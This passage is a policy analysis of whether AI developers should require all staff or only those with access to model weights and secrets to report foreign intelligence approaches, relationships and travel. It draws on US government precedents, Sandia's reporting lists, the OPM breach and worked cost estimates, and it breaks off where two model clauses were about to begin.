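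Reviewers can become a bottleneck too. According to the US Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), about 12,000 clearance cases were waiting for a decision at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency in March 2026. The agency had reduced its backlog of investigations, which sent a surge of finished cases to the officials who decide them. An AI developer could cause a similar surge if it made reporting easy without adding people to read the reports. The comparison is loose, because deciding on a clearance takes much more work than reading a report about a holiday or a conference dinner. In addition, 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations have a favorable result.

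### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how the number of people covered affects the reviewers' task. All the figures in it are invented for illustration.

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 500 have sensitive access. Foreign intelligence services approach employees 20 times a year, and 60 percent of those approaches target people with access. Each employee who must report outside contacts files four harmless reports a year, about things like trips and new acquaintances, and also reports half of the hostile approaches they receive. Employees who don't have to report contacts report no hostile approaches.

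| | Access-only duty | Whole-workforce duty |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless reports a year | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Hostile approaches reported a year | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless reports for each hostile one | About 333 | 2,000 |

Extending the duty to everyone brings in four more reports of hostile approaches and 18,000 more harmless reports, or 4,500 harmless reports for each additional hostile one. In general:

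**Extra harmless reports per extra hostile report = r × (N − A) ÷ [H × (1 − s) × q]**

N is the number of staff, A is the number with access, and r is the number of harmless reports per covered person. H is the number of hostile approaches, s is the share of approaches aimed at people with access, and q is the share of approaches that covered employees report.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

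| Changed assumption | Extra harmless reports per extra hostile report |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 |
| 40 hostile approaches a year | 2,250 |
| Employees without access report only a quarter of approaches | 9,000 |
| 90 percent of approaches go to people with access | 18,000 |
| 10 percent of approaches go to people with access | 2,000 |
| One harmless report a year for every ten people | About 113 |

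The result is proportional to each of these factors, so r, the number of harmless reports per person, matters most because it could plausibly vary most. It depends on what the company asks employees to report. Four a year is plausible if they must report private trips and foreign friendships. If they must report only suspicious approaches, most might file nothing in a typical year, and the extra burden would fall by a factor of 40. The volume argument is therefore strong against requiring all staff to report travel and relationships, but weak against requiring them all to report suspicious contacts.

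The share of approaches aimed at people with access, s, determines whether access is a sensible dividing line. In the main example, each additional hostile report from the rest of the workforce comes with 13.5 times as many harmless reports as one from people with access. That multiple equals (N − A) ÷ A × s ÷ (1 − s), so r and H don't affect it, and neither does q if both groups report equally often. If spies chose employees at random, 10 percent of approaches would go to the 10 percent of staff with access. The multiple would then be one, and reviewers would have to check the same number of harmless reports for each hostile one from either group.

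The financial cost is modest. At 15 minutes each, the 18,000 extra reports would take 4,500 hours a year, the full-time work of two or three people. A company with 5,000 staff and models worth hundreds of millions of dollars could afford that, and software could sort many of the routine reports.

Mistaken suspicion is a more serious problem. Suppose a first check picks out 90 percent of the hostile approaches but also flags 5 percent of the harmless reports. The security team would then investigate about 105 cases a year under the access-only duty, five of them real, and about 1,009 under the whole-workforce duty, nine of them real. The other thousand would be inquiries into innocent employees or acquaintances. Even formal procedures with legal review produce errors. According to ISOO's minutes, the Defense Department's hearings office examined 1,024 statements of the government's reasons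 for denying or revoking a clearance in a year, and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate.

The model gives every report of a hostile contact the same value, which probably understates the case for limiting the duty to staff with access. A warning from someone who can copy the weights is likely to prevent more harm than one from someone who cannot.

### The register as a target

A reporting duty limited to people with access requires a list of those people, and their reports describe their relatives, partners and travel. A spy who stole these files would learn whom to approach and how.

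The best-known example is the theft of background investigation files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. In September 2015, OPM put the number of people affected at 21.5 million and raised its estimate of stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million sets to 5.6 million (OPM 2015). An OPM summary in the Homeland Security Digital Library divides the total into 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or live-in partners. The files held the second group's private details only because of someone else's job.

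Some of the stolen personnel files covered mental health, sexual history and relatives abroad whom a foreign government might blackmail. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* cites three former officials who said that Chinese intelligence began to identify undercover CIA officers in Africa and Europe around 2013, sometimes as soon as the officers had cleared passport control. US officials believed that China had combined the personnel files with travel and health data.

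In a few cases, Chinese and Russian operatives abroad approached the spouses of officials whose sensitive work should have been hard to discover. Officials also wondered whether the breach explained a rise in attempts to recruit Chinese American translators when they visited family in China. This account depends mostly on the memories and inferences of former officials, who had no direct proof of how China identified anyone. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argued at the time that the United States could limit the damage because it knew what the thieves had taken.

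A stolen register can also expose people who are missing from it. An article on the defense policy site War on the Rocks pointed out that some intelligence agencies did not process their clearances through OPM. An American official whose name was absent from the OPM files might therefore be a spy. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* relayed a Washington Post report that the CIA had pulled officers out of Beijing because someone could compare the files with a list of embassy staff. A thief could similarly compare an AI company's register with employees' public profiles to work out who has access and who does not.

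This is a serious objection to keeping such records carelessly, but it doesn't clearly favor a wider duty. The company needs authorization lists to run its compartments, so a register of people with access will exist regardless of who has to report contacts. Requiring the whole workforce to report relationships would add details of thousands of other people's private lives to the files.

Even an ordinary staff directory can reveal who does sensitive work. In October 2026, activists published a searchable database of more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It gave their names, offices, contact details and assignments, and exposed undercover investigators, according to Newsday's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026). The hackers told Starks (2026), in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*,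 that they got the data from the service staff use to log in to internal systems. Okta, which provides the service, said it had no evidence of a breach of its data or systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel*, warned that foreign intelligence services could use the details to send officials messages that look legitimate.

Starks found that the DHS data included information about former leaders who had left one of its agencies years earlier. An AI developer could reduce its exposure by deleting disclosures once it no longer needs them. It could also store them separately from the authorization lists, so that someone who stole one would not automatically get the other.

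### Marking out the people worth recruiting

A reporting duty that applies only to people with access may let spies learn who they are without stealing anything. An employee who must seek approval for a holiday, or who tells a new foreign friend that she will have to report their friendship, reveals something about her job. Foreign Policy reports a similar case at the US embassy in Moscow, where American officials concluded that Russian intelligence had identified some undercover CIA officers, probably because their payroll payments differed from those of real diplomats.

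A whole-workforce duty would have the advantage of removing this signal. A company with an access-only duty could try to obscure the signal by placing some employees without access under the same rules. Those employees would then give up privacy only to provide cover for others, which conflicts with the principle that intrusion should match potential harm.

How much a reporting duty reveals about someone's access depends on what outsiders already know. Kyzer (2026) warned in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* that foreign adversaries exploit résumés, recruiting and professional relationships to pursue sensitive information. A researcher who publishes papers on training methods and names her team on her résumé has already told them where she works and on what, so the duty reveals almost nothing more about her. It could reveal much more about an engineer with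 a vague job title who looks after the servers that hold the model weights. The company could protect him by offering all staff the same travel briefing and handling approvals privately, so that most of his colleagues would not know which rules applied to him.

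## The case for covering the whole workforce

The main reason to cover the whole workforce is that employees without current access to a compartment may still be useful to a spy. They include people who will join the compartment next year, people who left it last year, and people who can arrange an introduction to someone inside. An access-only duty requires none of them to report an approach. This gap is a stronger reason to make everyone report suspicious contacts than to make everyone disclose relationships.

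### How a spy reaches someone with access

Suppose a spy wants a company's secret training method but doesn't know which employees have access to it. Posing as a headhunter, he asks one of the company's recruiters which research teams are growing, and learns the name of a team leader. Then he calls the team leader's assistant, posing as a conference organizer, and asks about the leader's travel plans. When he meets the team leader at a conference, he mentions both colleagues by name and seems to be a friend of the company. If only staff with access have to report outside contacts, she is the only one of the three who has to report him, and by then he has a convincing story. A report from the recruiter or the assistant could have warned her before the meeting.

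The Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, which applies to employees of an Australian state, describes parts of this method. Its list of contacts to report includes introductions through a third party. One of its warning signs is an introduction to a second person who takes the same strong interest in an employee's work. The protocol also warns that some attempts to collect information are entirely opportunistic. People who collect information this way talk to whichever employees are available, whether or not those employees have access to weights or secrets.

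Other sources suggest that spies often choose their targets in advance. According to *Security Awareness and Reporting of Foreign Contacts* (1993), a summary of a US presidential directive known as NSC-12, recruitment attempts almost always follow detailed planning and a thorough assessment of the target. INSA, an association for the US intelligence and security industry, warns that China uses commercial, public and stolen data to target people who can grant access. Some employees identify themselves by revealing online that they hold a security clearance. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) announced an order requiring government bodies to manage this risk.

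A spy with good data on a company's staff doesn't need help from its recruiter. He may still want help from a team leader's assistant, because he can't learn from a list of names when the leader will be alone at a hotel or what would make her trust a stranger.

### Employees who gain or lose access

A consultant might meet a junior engineer from a product team at an alumni dinner and pay her to write two short articles about the AI industry. Eighteen months later, she joins the team that trains the company's models and gains access to restricted information, and the consultant starts asking about training runs. A reporting duty limited to staff with such access covers her only from the day she gets it. By then she has taken his money and may fear losing the new job if she reports him, whereas she had little to lose by telling someone when he first offered to pay her.

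The company could narrow this gap by asking every new member of a compartment about past approaches by outsiders. But the new member would have to remember a conversation that seemed unimportant at the time, and disclose it when doing so could block a promotion.

Some people plan to gain access from the start. An intelligence service can train its own agent and help that person become a strong candidate for a sensitive job, a method Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call candidate placement. They describe it as costly but highly effective, and consider planted employees difficult to detect.

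Planted employees won't report their own handlers, even if they have a duty to. Extending the duty to all staff could still help if it covers approaches by coworkers, because a planted employee who hasn't yet gained access to a compartment may question colleagues who also lack access, and those colleagues would then have to report it. However, the risk of planted employees is mainly a reason to screen candidates carefully and to use compartments, which at ISL4 would confine a planted employee to one set of secrets.

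A reporting duty that covers only staff with access could lapse too early. If a researcher moves to the policy team, her duty could end on the day the company takes her off the authorization list, although she could still explain the training method to an outside contact. A duty on all staff would continue to cover her. So would an access-only duty that lasted for a fixed period after access ended, which would be a smaller change. The right period depends on the secret, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

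### Assistants, recruiters and help desks

An executive assistant may know no technical secrets, but she can schedule a stranger to meet a research director. A recruiter can get a spy's candidate an interview. A help-desk technician can reset a researcher's password for a caller impersonating the researcher, and a spy who takes over the technician's own account can send staff instructions that look routine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that remote work makes impersonation easier because people have fewer chances to ask a colleague informally whether she sent an email.

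If the rule also covered staff who control other people's access, it would include help-desk staff but not assistants and recruiters, who control only introductions. Extending it to everyone who can arrange a meeting with a researcher would bring in event planners, press officers and perhaps much of the sales team. A rule for all staff would be easier to explain.

### Secrets that employees do not recognize

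Suppose a customer support engineer reads an internal post about a promising training method that the research team abandoned after months of failure. At a meetup, she tells a stranger that her company no longer uses the method. She thinks of this as gossip, but it could save a rival those months of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues tracked the importance of knowing what does not work as one theme in their workshop's discussions of algorithmic secrets.

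Software can also pass secrets to people who aren't on any authorization list. An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might suggest a secret technique to a programmer who lacks permission to open the files containing it. The programmer could easily mistake it for ordinary code.

A duty to report attempts to obtain secrets does little for these employees, because they don't know that they have any. The rule has to depend on the stranger's behavior instead. The Victorian Government's protocol takes this approach. It states that the information a foreign service wants need not be sensitive or classified. Employees are expected to watch for signs such as inappropriate gifts or an excessive interest in their work or personal lives, and to report a suspicious contact even if they disclosed nothing. Skilled elicitation feels like an ordinary conversation, though, so a wider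 duty would probably catch mainly clumsy or repeated attempts.

### Colleagues who notice an approach

At a conference, an office manager sees the same man buy drinks for two of her company's researchers on different evenings. He tells one that he works for a bank and the other that he runs a startup. Neither researcher finds him suspicious, and only the office manager has heard both stories.

Even if all staff had to report their own contacts, the rule would not cover her unless it also included approaches to other people. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, encourages staff to report suspicious situations that they "observe or experience". A 1996 Defense Department directive went further by requiring all the department's employees to report people or events that could threaten its staff, resources or classified information. PERSEREC's *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs*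 (1998), a review by the department's personnel security research center, describes this directive as the basis of its awareness program.

When an employee volunteers secrets to a foreign service, no recruiter has approached them, so colleagues may be the only source of a warning. PERSEREC considered such volunteers the main source of espionage in the years before its review.

If the company asks employees to report approaches to colleagues, some might report a coworker's friends simply for being foreign. The company can reduce this risk by asking for facts about what the outsider did, such as giving two different accounts of his job.

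### How experts rated the threat

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal algorithmic secrets, seven of which they classed as human intelligence, or spying through people. These were bribery, extortion, seduction, candidate placement, pressure on the organization itself, elicitation and the use of former employees. RAND's earlier list for model weights did not include the last two.

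Experts consulted for the study judged several methods, including social engineering and exploiting former employees, feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These methods rely mainly on the defender's human and procedural failures, so they require little technical skill. The study's summary describes human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level, but this seems too broad for candidate placement, which requires money and years of preparation.

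These findings draw on the same 20 workshop participants and eight interviews as RAND's ISL4 rules. For each method, experts answered yes or no to whether each of five classes of attacker could use it. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a feasibility scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack was possible. The scores aren't based on incident data and don't measure how often the attack happens or how much it yields. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, although elicitation depends heavily on how researchers talk to outsiders.

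The ratings also don't separate approaches to people with access from approaches to everyone else. They are a reason to take human spies seriously, but they can't show how many more approaches would be revealed by requiring the whole workforce to report.

### The precedent of NSC-12

The US government has applied a reporting duty to its whole workforce since the Cold War. The White House's *Reporting Hostile Contacts and Security Awareness* (1985), a directive signed by President Reagan, told every department and agency to require reports from its employees in two situations:

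- Someone of any nationality seeks illegal or unauthorized access to classified or otherwise sensitive information.
- The employee is concerned that a foreign entity may be trying to exploit them.

The directive included every agency on the grounds that agencies that don't handle classified information could also lose information or technology important to national security. It also recognized that spies may target employees for either their access or their job functions. An assistant who keeps a research director's calendar, for example, could be targeted for their job function.

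The 1985 directive added a third and much broader duty. Employees had to report contacts with citizens of the Soviet bloc and any other country their agency designated with the FBI. In *Reporting Contacts with Nationals of Foreign Nations* (1988), Attorney General Edwin Meese listed 28 countries and political entities for the Department of Justice, including China, Poland, South Africa and Taiwan. All department employees had to report every written or oral contact with citizens of those places, which, read literally, included a letter to a typist from a cousin in Warsaw.

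NSC-12, which President Clinton's administration issued in August 1993, kept the first two duties. *Security Awareness and Reporting of Foreign Contacts* describes them as applying to government employees, with no condition that the employee have a clearance or sensitive access. Neither this description nor PERSEREC's account of NSC-12 mentions a list of countries. PERSEREC refers only to contacts in which a foreign citizen seeks unauthorized access to information, and adds that agencies must protect employees' privacy and freedom of association. NSC-12 is therefore a good precedent for requiring everyone to report suspicious contacts, but not for requiring everyone to disclose relationships.

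It also weakens the argument from SEAD 3's limited duty to report attempted elicitation. NSC-12 had given federal employees a similar duty 23 years earlier, regardless of their access. SEAD 3's narrower scope is therefore poor evidence that the government saw no value in reports from everyone else.

NSC-12 is a less direct precedent for private companies. Its summary sets out separate rules for contractors, which concern classified information and require only employees with clearances to report contacts with known or suspected foreign intelligence officers. An AI developer resembles a contractor more than a government department, although most of its secrets are not classified.

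Evidence on how well the government's programs worked is limited. PERSEREC studied awareness programs at 31 agencies and surveyed 1,401 people who had attended briefings. About three-quarters of their ratings were above average or excellent. But many of the training materials lacked clear instructions on how and when to report suspicious activity, and PERSEREC acknowledged that it could not measure whether the briefings had protected any information or deterred any spies.

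The programs did not always need many staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had one person prepare and deliver threat information to new employees and travelers. A company could probably afford something similar, though it would need more people to follow up on reports.

### Official advice to employers

Advice from allied governments generally directs warnings and reporting channels at all staff. *Think before you link*, a campaign by Britain's National Protective Security Authority, covers hostile approaches on professional networking sites. Its list of likely targets includes people in companies and universities who have direct or indirect access to classified or commercially sensitive technology. The campaign advises staff to report a suspicious profile to their security manager and remove it from their network.

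NPSA suggests including these warnings in briefings for new and departing employees. This would reach the junior engineer before she joins a compartment and remind a researcher who is leaving that her knowledge may still attract spies. NPSA's plan has four to six weeks of preparation, a 12-week campaign and four weeks of evaluation, when the employer reviews its reporting statistics. An AI developer could use the same method to compare how many useful reports come from staff with and without access.

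On its online portal for businesses and universities, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, advises anyone concerned about espionage or foreign interference to contact their company's security manager first. They can report directly to ASIO if they have no suitable contact or the company doesn't resolve the concern. This advice applies regardless of the person's access. Berkeley Lab is mainly concerned about attempts to obtain non-public information, including inquiries about facilities and employees. Administrative staff could receive these as easily as researchers.

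This guidance supports a reporting channel for everyone more than a binding duty, because much of it encourages employees to report without threatening penalties. Its wording can also cover more than an employer might want. JCU's *Foreign Contact Concern Report*, a form from James Cook University in Australia, covers contact with a foreign citizen that seems suspicious, persistent or unusual, "or becomes ongoing". On a literal reading, a lecturer might have to report an ordinary friendship with a foreign colleague. An AI developer that applied this phrase to its whole workforce would effectively require staff to disclose personal relationships.

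### Former employees and suppliers

A reporting duty that covers the whole workforce also has gaps, because it ends when employment does. Two years after leaving, a researcher may take a paid call from someone who claims to be an investment analyst. For former employees, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend nondisclosure agreements, screening when people leave and clear warnings about unauthorized sharing, but not a continuing duty to report approaches.

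A company's exit agreements could require former employees to keep reporting outside contacts, but the company would have little power to enforce this. It can't suspend access that former employees no longer have, and it may never learn that a contact took place. Giving them a named person to ask for advice might produce more reports than threatening legal action.

Suppliers' staff can be equally useful to a spy. A stranger might pay a cleaner from an outside firm to photograph a whiteboard, or ask a cooling technician how a data center is laid out. A reporting duty in the developer's employee handbook covers neither of them. The developer would have to include the duty in its contracts and require each supplier to extend it to its own workers and subcontractors. Those workers would also need a direct line to the developer's security team, because a supplier might hide an incident for fear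 of losing the contract, and one that is a front for a foreign intelligence service will report nothing.

An access-only duty can cover contractors whom an employees-only rule would miss. If the duty depends on sensitivity levels that also cover outside developers' staff, as in the SL5 Standard, a contractor who works inside a compartment would have to report. A company that wants to cover everyone needs to define its workforce to include contractors, temporary staff and interns.

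### Acting on a report

Suppose a receptionist reports that a caller asked who runs the company's largest computing cluster. The security team can warn the person who runs it, ask whether other offices have received similar calls, and give the reception desk a standard reply. To do this, the team needs to know who that person is and which compartments they can enter, so a company that covers everyone still needs accurate access records.

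The team must also avoid revealing more than the caller already knows. Telling the receptionist whom it has warned would confirm that person's importance to someone who had no need to know. A general warning to all staff about the caller's story would be safer, though a spy who hears of it may change the story.

If the company has nobody to follow up, a report may sit unread while the outside contact tries another office, and requiring more people to report would only add to the backlog. A government agency can sometimes follow up when a small company cannot. In the Victorian Government's system, officials assess each contact report and, where appropriate, pass it to ASIO and the state police. ASIO uses the reports to advise the national government on foreign espionage. A report can therefore contribute to a wider pattern even when the employee's own office can do nothing with it.

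## The case for two tiers

A two-tier duty would require all staff to report approaches, but only those with sensitive access to disclose relationships and give notice of travel. The argument for this is that a standing duty to disclose private matters burdens employees far more than an occasional report about a stranger. Requiring everyone to report approaches would close many of the gaps in an access-only duty, and the company would not have to collect private details about people who could do little harm.

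The US Department of Energy's *Personnel Security Information Reporting Form* (2025) takes an estimated three minutes to complete, but its questions are intrusive. For example, an employee with a close foreign friend must estimate how often the two of them meet, call, text and use social media together.

The department requires employees to report attempted elicitation, blackmail or contact with foreign intelligence directly to their security or counterintelligence office, not on this form. An AI developer could likewise have staff report an approach by phone and a relationship on a form.

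### The reporting list at Sandia National Laboratories

Sandia National Laboratories, which a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, has one reporting list for people with and without security clearances. *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2026) contains 40 items for the workforce and six more for managers. People who hold or have applied for a clearance must report all 40, while everyone else must report only the 15 that Sandia labels "Uncleared". The deadline is two working days unless an item specifies another.

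| Subject | Everyone must report | Only clearance holders and applicants must report |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | Requests from foreign nationals that could be attempts at exploitation or elicitation | Contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity; anyone's attempt to get classified or legally protected information by elicitation, blackmail, coercion or enticement |
| Relationships | Substantive contact with any foreign national | Marriage; living with a partner; living with a foreign national for over 30 days; an immediate relative's move to or from a sensitive country |
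| Travel | Trips to sensitive countries; trips anywhere that involve sensitive subjects | All private foreign trips, 30 days ahead; unplanned foreign contacts and odd incidents on those trips |
| Foreign activities | Online events with a foreign host; research programs, jobs and grants sponsored by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia | Foreign businesses, bank accounts, property, passports and votes; applications for foreign citizenship; adoption of foreign children |
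| Personal matters | A change of citizenship; a positive drug test | Arrests, debts, windfalls, name changes, drug use, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and hospital stays for mental health |
| Workplace | Security incidents, theft, fraud, illegal drugs and counterfeit parts | Worrying behavior by other clearance holders and applicants |

The previous year's list from Sandia National Laboratories (2025) had the same 40 items and the same deadline but the opposite default. All staff had to report everything except the items in red, which applied only to clearance holders and applicants. Someone without a clearance who printed the list in black and white could have reported a bankruptcy unnecessarily. The 2026 list avoids this with a written label.

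Sandia's division differs from a two-tier duty in two ways. First, everyone must report "substantive contact," which means a lasting personal or professional relationship that involves an emotional bond or substantial sharing of information, with an exception for family members. A groundskeeper with no clearance would have to report a lasting romantic relationship with a Canadian.

Second, the duty to report approaches has a gap for people without clearances. They must report suspicious requests from foreign nationals. But if an American tried to charm secrets out of a secretary without a clearance, she might not have to report him unless his conduct counted as a security incident, because the item that covers such an approach applies only to clearance holders and applicants. The gap is serious because a foreign intelligence service can hire an American.

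Sandia's list seems to combine duties from two government programs with different aims. In *DOE Reporting Requirements Overview*, a Sandia briefing, Munson says the personnel security duties apply to people who hold or have applied for a clearance. The duties on everyone else probably come from the Department of Energy's counterintelligence rules. The department's *Counterintelligence Program* (2004) aimed to protect unclassified and proprietary information as well as secrets. It required managers to make sure all employees knew they had to report suspicious requests from foreign nationals, and requests from anyone for unauthorized access to sensitive information.

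The 2004 order therefore covered the American with the secretary. It also required all employees to report substantive relationships, but only those with people affiliated with sensitive countries. Sandia's current rule covers foreign nationals from any country.

Sandia is good evidence that one employer can apply different duties to different staff from a single two-page list. It is weaker evidence for limiting relationship disclosure to people with access, because Sandia asks everyone for some of this information. A nuclear weapons laboratory may have more reason to ask everyone than an AI developer does, especially if its staff without clearances work close to classified projects. Neither year's list gives the number of hostile approaches that the reports have revealed.

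### How the contractor rules separate the duties

The US industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, also treats approaches to employees separately from facts about their lives. The eCFR version puts suspicious contacts in their own paragraph, apart from "adverse information" that casts doubt on an employee's eligibility for classified access. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which added the SEAD 3 duties to the rule, describes them as reports of activities that may affect a person's continued eligibility. It applies them only to contractor staff who are eligible for classified access.

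Exum and McEllen warn in a briefing for contractors, *SEAD-3 Reporting Requirements & Standard Practice Procedures*, that SEAD 3 does not replace the duty to report suspicious contacts. A SEAD 3 report helps the government decide whether to keep trusting an employee, while a suspicious-contact report helps it find out what a foreign service is doing. DCSA's *Reporting the Threat* calls timely and accurate reporting by contractors the agency's primary tool for detecting foreign attempts to collect information from them.

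The contractor rule is only a partial precedent, because its paragraph on suspicious contacts mostly concerns approaches to employees eligible for classified access. But the paragraph also requires companies to report efforts to gain unauthorized access to a cleared facility "by any means". If a stranger asked a receptionist without a clearance to let him in through a side door, her employer would have to report it. The company could do that only if she told someone, so it has good reason to require reports from her too.

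### A guide to reportable relationships

Relationship disclosure is also much harder to explain than a duty to report approaches. Exum and McEllen reproduce a Defense Department exercise that helps employees with clearances decide whether to report a contact. It has eight questions:

1. Have you had unofficial contact with someone you know or suspect is associated with a foreign intelligence entity? If so, report it.
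2. Is the relationship a marriage, civil union or legally recognized domestic partnership? People eligible for Top Secret access, or its Energy Department equivalent, must report it, whatever the partner's nationality.
3. Does the person live with you as a partner? The same people must report this.
4. Are you adopting a child who is not a US citizen? The same people must report this too.
5. Is the person a US citizen or national? If so, do not report the contact.
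6. Is it a continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, intimacy or personal obligation? If so, report it.
7. Do you know the foreign national's name and nationality, have you shared private information with them, and do you expect further contact? If all three are true, report it.
8. Have you shared a home with a foreign roommate for more than 30 days? If so, report it.

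Someone who is unsure of an answer must usually ask their company's security officer.

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance tells a French acquaintance at his gym about his divorce. He can answer no to the first six questions, since he feels no particular affection for her. He must still report her under question 7 if he knows her name and nationality and expects to see her again. If they had talked only about sport, he would have nothing to report.

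Only the first question is about a hostile approach. An engineer who relied on this guide alone could also conclude from question 5 that he should ignore an American who kept asking about classified work, although the separate rule on suspicious contacts applies regardless of nationality.

The Energy Department had similar difficulties. The Department of Energy's *Reportable Contacts FAQ* explains that the department dropped the term "close and continuing" contact because it had caused confusion. The FAQ relies on examples instead, all of which involve citizens of sensitive countries who are not US permanent residents:

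- An employee has told a friend he meets at baseball games about his failing marriage, and feels grateful for the friend's support. He must report the friendship.
- Parents chat about sport and current events at their children's soccer matches. They have nothing to report.
- An employee regularly gets free investment advice from a neighbor. He need not report it unless the relationship grows closer or the neighbor tries to exploit it.
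- An employee has had a Chinese friend since graduate school. She needs to report the friendship only once, unless something changes.

An AI developer could teach these distinctions to the few hundred people who handle its most valuable secrets. Teaching them to all staff would take more effort, and the extra reports would contain a lot of information about employees whom a spy could use only indirectly.

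### The cost of reports from everyone

Under a two-tier duty at the invented company with 5,000 staff, the 500 people with access would still file four harmless reports a year each, mostly about trips and relationships. The other 4,500 would report only suspicious contacts, and each would file an average of one harmless report every ten years.

| | Access-only duty | Two-tier duty | Whole-workforce duty |
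|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless reports a year | 2,000 | 2,450 | 20,000 |
| Hostile approaches reported a year | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless reports for each hostile one | About 333 | 245 | 2,000 |

The two-tier duty brings in four more reports of hostile contacts than an access-only duty, and 450 more reports of harmless ones. That is about 113 harmless reports for each additional hostile contact reported, compared with 4,500 if everyone also had to report trips and relationships. At 15 minutes each, the security team could read the 450 reports in about 113 hours, or roughly three weeks of one person's time.

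With the same first check as before, the company would investigate about 130 cases a year, compared with 105 under the access-only duty. That check flags 5 percent of harmless reports, which may be too low for reports that employees file because something seemed odd. But even if half of the 450 harmless reports from people without access led to an investigation, the total would be about 334.

These results depend on how people without access behave. If they reported every strange message from a recruiter, they might each file one harmless report a year, and each additional hostile report would come with 1,125 harmless ones. If they reported only a tenth of hostile approaches, instead of the half assumed here, there would be about 563 harmless reports for each additional hostile one. The wording of the rule and the quality of the training therefore matter a great deal.

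ClearanceJobs asked in *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) whether the volume of contacts reportable under SEAD 3 would bury the few that pose a real risk. A company can reduce this danger by handling reports of suspicious contacts separately. Suppose the four reports that each person with access files a year also include an average of 0.1 harmless reports about suspicious contacts. The security team would then have 510 suspicious-contact reports to read closely, ten of them about hostile approaches. It could process the other 1,950 reports, about trips and relationships, more routinely.

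The example counts only reports of hostile approaches, so it gives no value to the early warning that relationship disclosures can provide.

### Vague rules

A duty to report anything "suspicious" could lead some employees to stay silent for fear of looking foolish and others to report people merely for being foreign. Sandia's rule for all staff encourages the second mistake because it covers only requests from foreign nationals. The Victorian Government's rule covers contact with anyone but, like James Cook University's form, includes the overly broad phrase "becomes ongoing".

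A company can avoid much of this by describing the conduct that staff must report. The National Academies' *Suspicious Encounter/Contact Reporting* (2022) defines a suspicious encounter as one in which someone, regardless of nationality, illicitly tries to get sensitive information or access to it. Employees would still have to judge what is illicit, so examples help. The Energy Department's 2004 order gave several, including a request for documents unrelated to a meeting's purpose and a request to carry a package back to the United States.

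Penalties for failing to report could make vague rules worse. The Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011) requires the department's personnel to report listed contacts, activities and behaviors associated with foreign intelligence, and those who don't may face judicial or administrative action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* objected that this requirement "effectively deputizes millions" of employees as counterintelligence agents or informants.

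An AI developer could limit this problem by asking most staff to report only approaches made to them or their colleagues, and by disciplining them only for deliberate concealment. It could be stricter with staff who have access to model weights or algorithmic secrets, since they accepted additional duties.

### Approaches that seem ordinary

A duty to report suspicious contacts does little against an intelligence officer who spends months being pleasant before asking for anything improper. People with access should therefore also have to disclose relationships, reporting a new foreign friend whether or not they have noticed anything wrong.

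Sandia applies some fact-based rules to everyone. For example, all staff must report taking part in an online event with a foreign host, even if nothing odd happens. At an AI developer, this rule could cover every researcher who watched a seminar from a university in Toronto, and the reports would soon outnumber the suspicious contacts. A two-tier duty avoids that volume, but its drawback is that it misses more of the skilled approaches to people without access, which can still lead a spy to someone with access.

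The company can get some of the missed reports by accepting them late. A product engineer might realize only at a third dinner that a consultant always asks about the same research team. She should be able to report all three dinners without having to explain why she didn't report the first.

### Changing roles

Two sets of duties could confuse people who change jobs. An employee who joins a compartment might keep following the lighter rules, and one who leaves might think no rules apply any more. ClearanceJobs described a similar problem in 2019, when the government's clearance questionnaire and SEAD 3 defined reportable contacts differently and people with clearances didn't know which to follow.

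A single list like Sandia's makes this less likely, because people who gain access already know the list and only have to start following the rest of it. Starting the duties early can also help. At Sandia, clearance applicants have the same duties as clearance holders, and Exum and McEllen note that contractors' duties depend on eligibility for access and start while the government is still processing a clearance. An AI developer could apply its relationship rules when someone asks to join a compartment, so that the security team learns about close ties before it grants access.

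New members would also need to know whether the rules cover the past. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE & SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest FAQs* (2025), the rules on private travel and several financial matters are not retroactive, but the lab urges clearance holders and applicants to consider reporting any listed item they have never disclosed. A developer could ask staff to report current relationships without asking about past private travel.

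A formal exit reminds people of their remaining duties. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest* explains that people who give up a clearance must sign a statement because they are still responsible for protecting sensitive information. A researcher who moves to an AI developer's policy team could sign a similar statement. Under a two-tier duty, she would eventually stop disclosing relationships, but she would have to report suspicious approaches for as long as she worked at the developer.

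### Two model clauses

The following clauses illustrate how a company might write the two tiers. They are not legal advice, and no company is known to use them.

Illustrative clause for all staff, including contractors:

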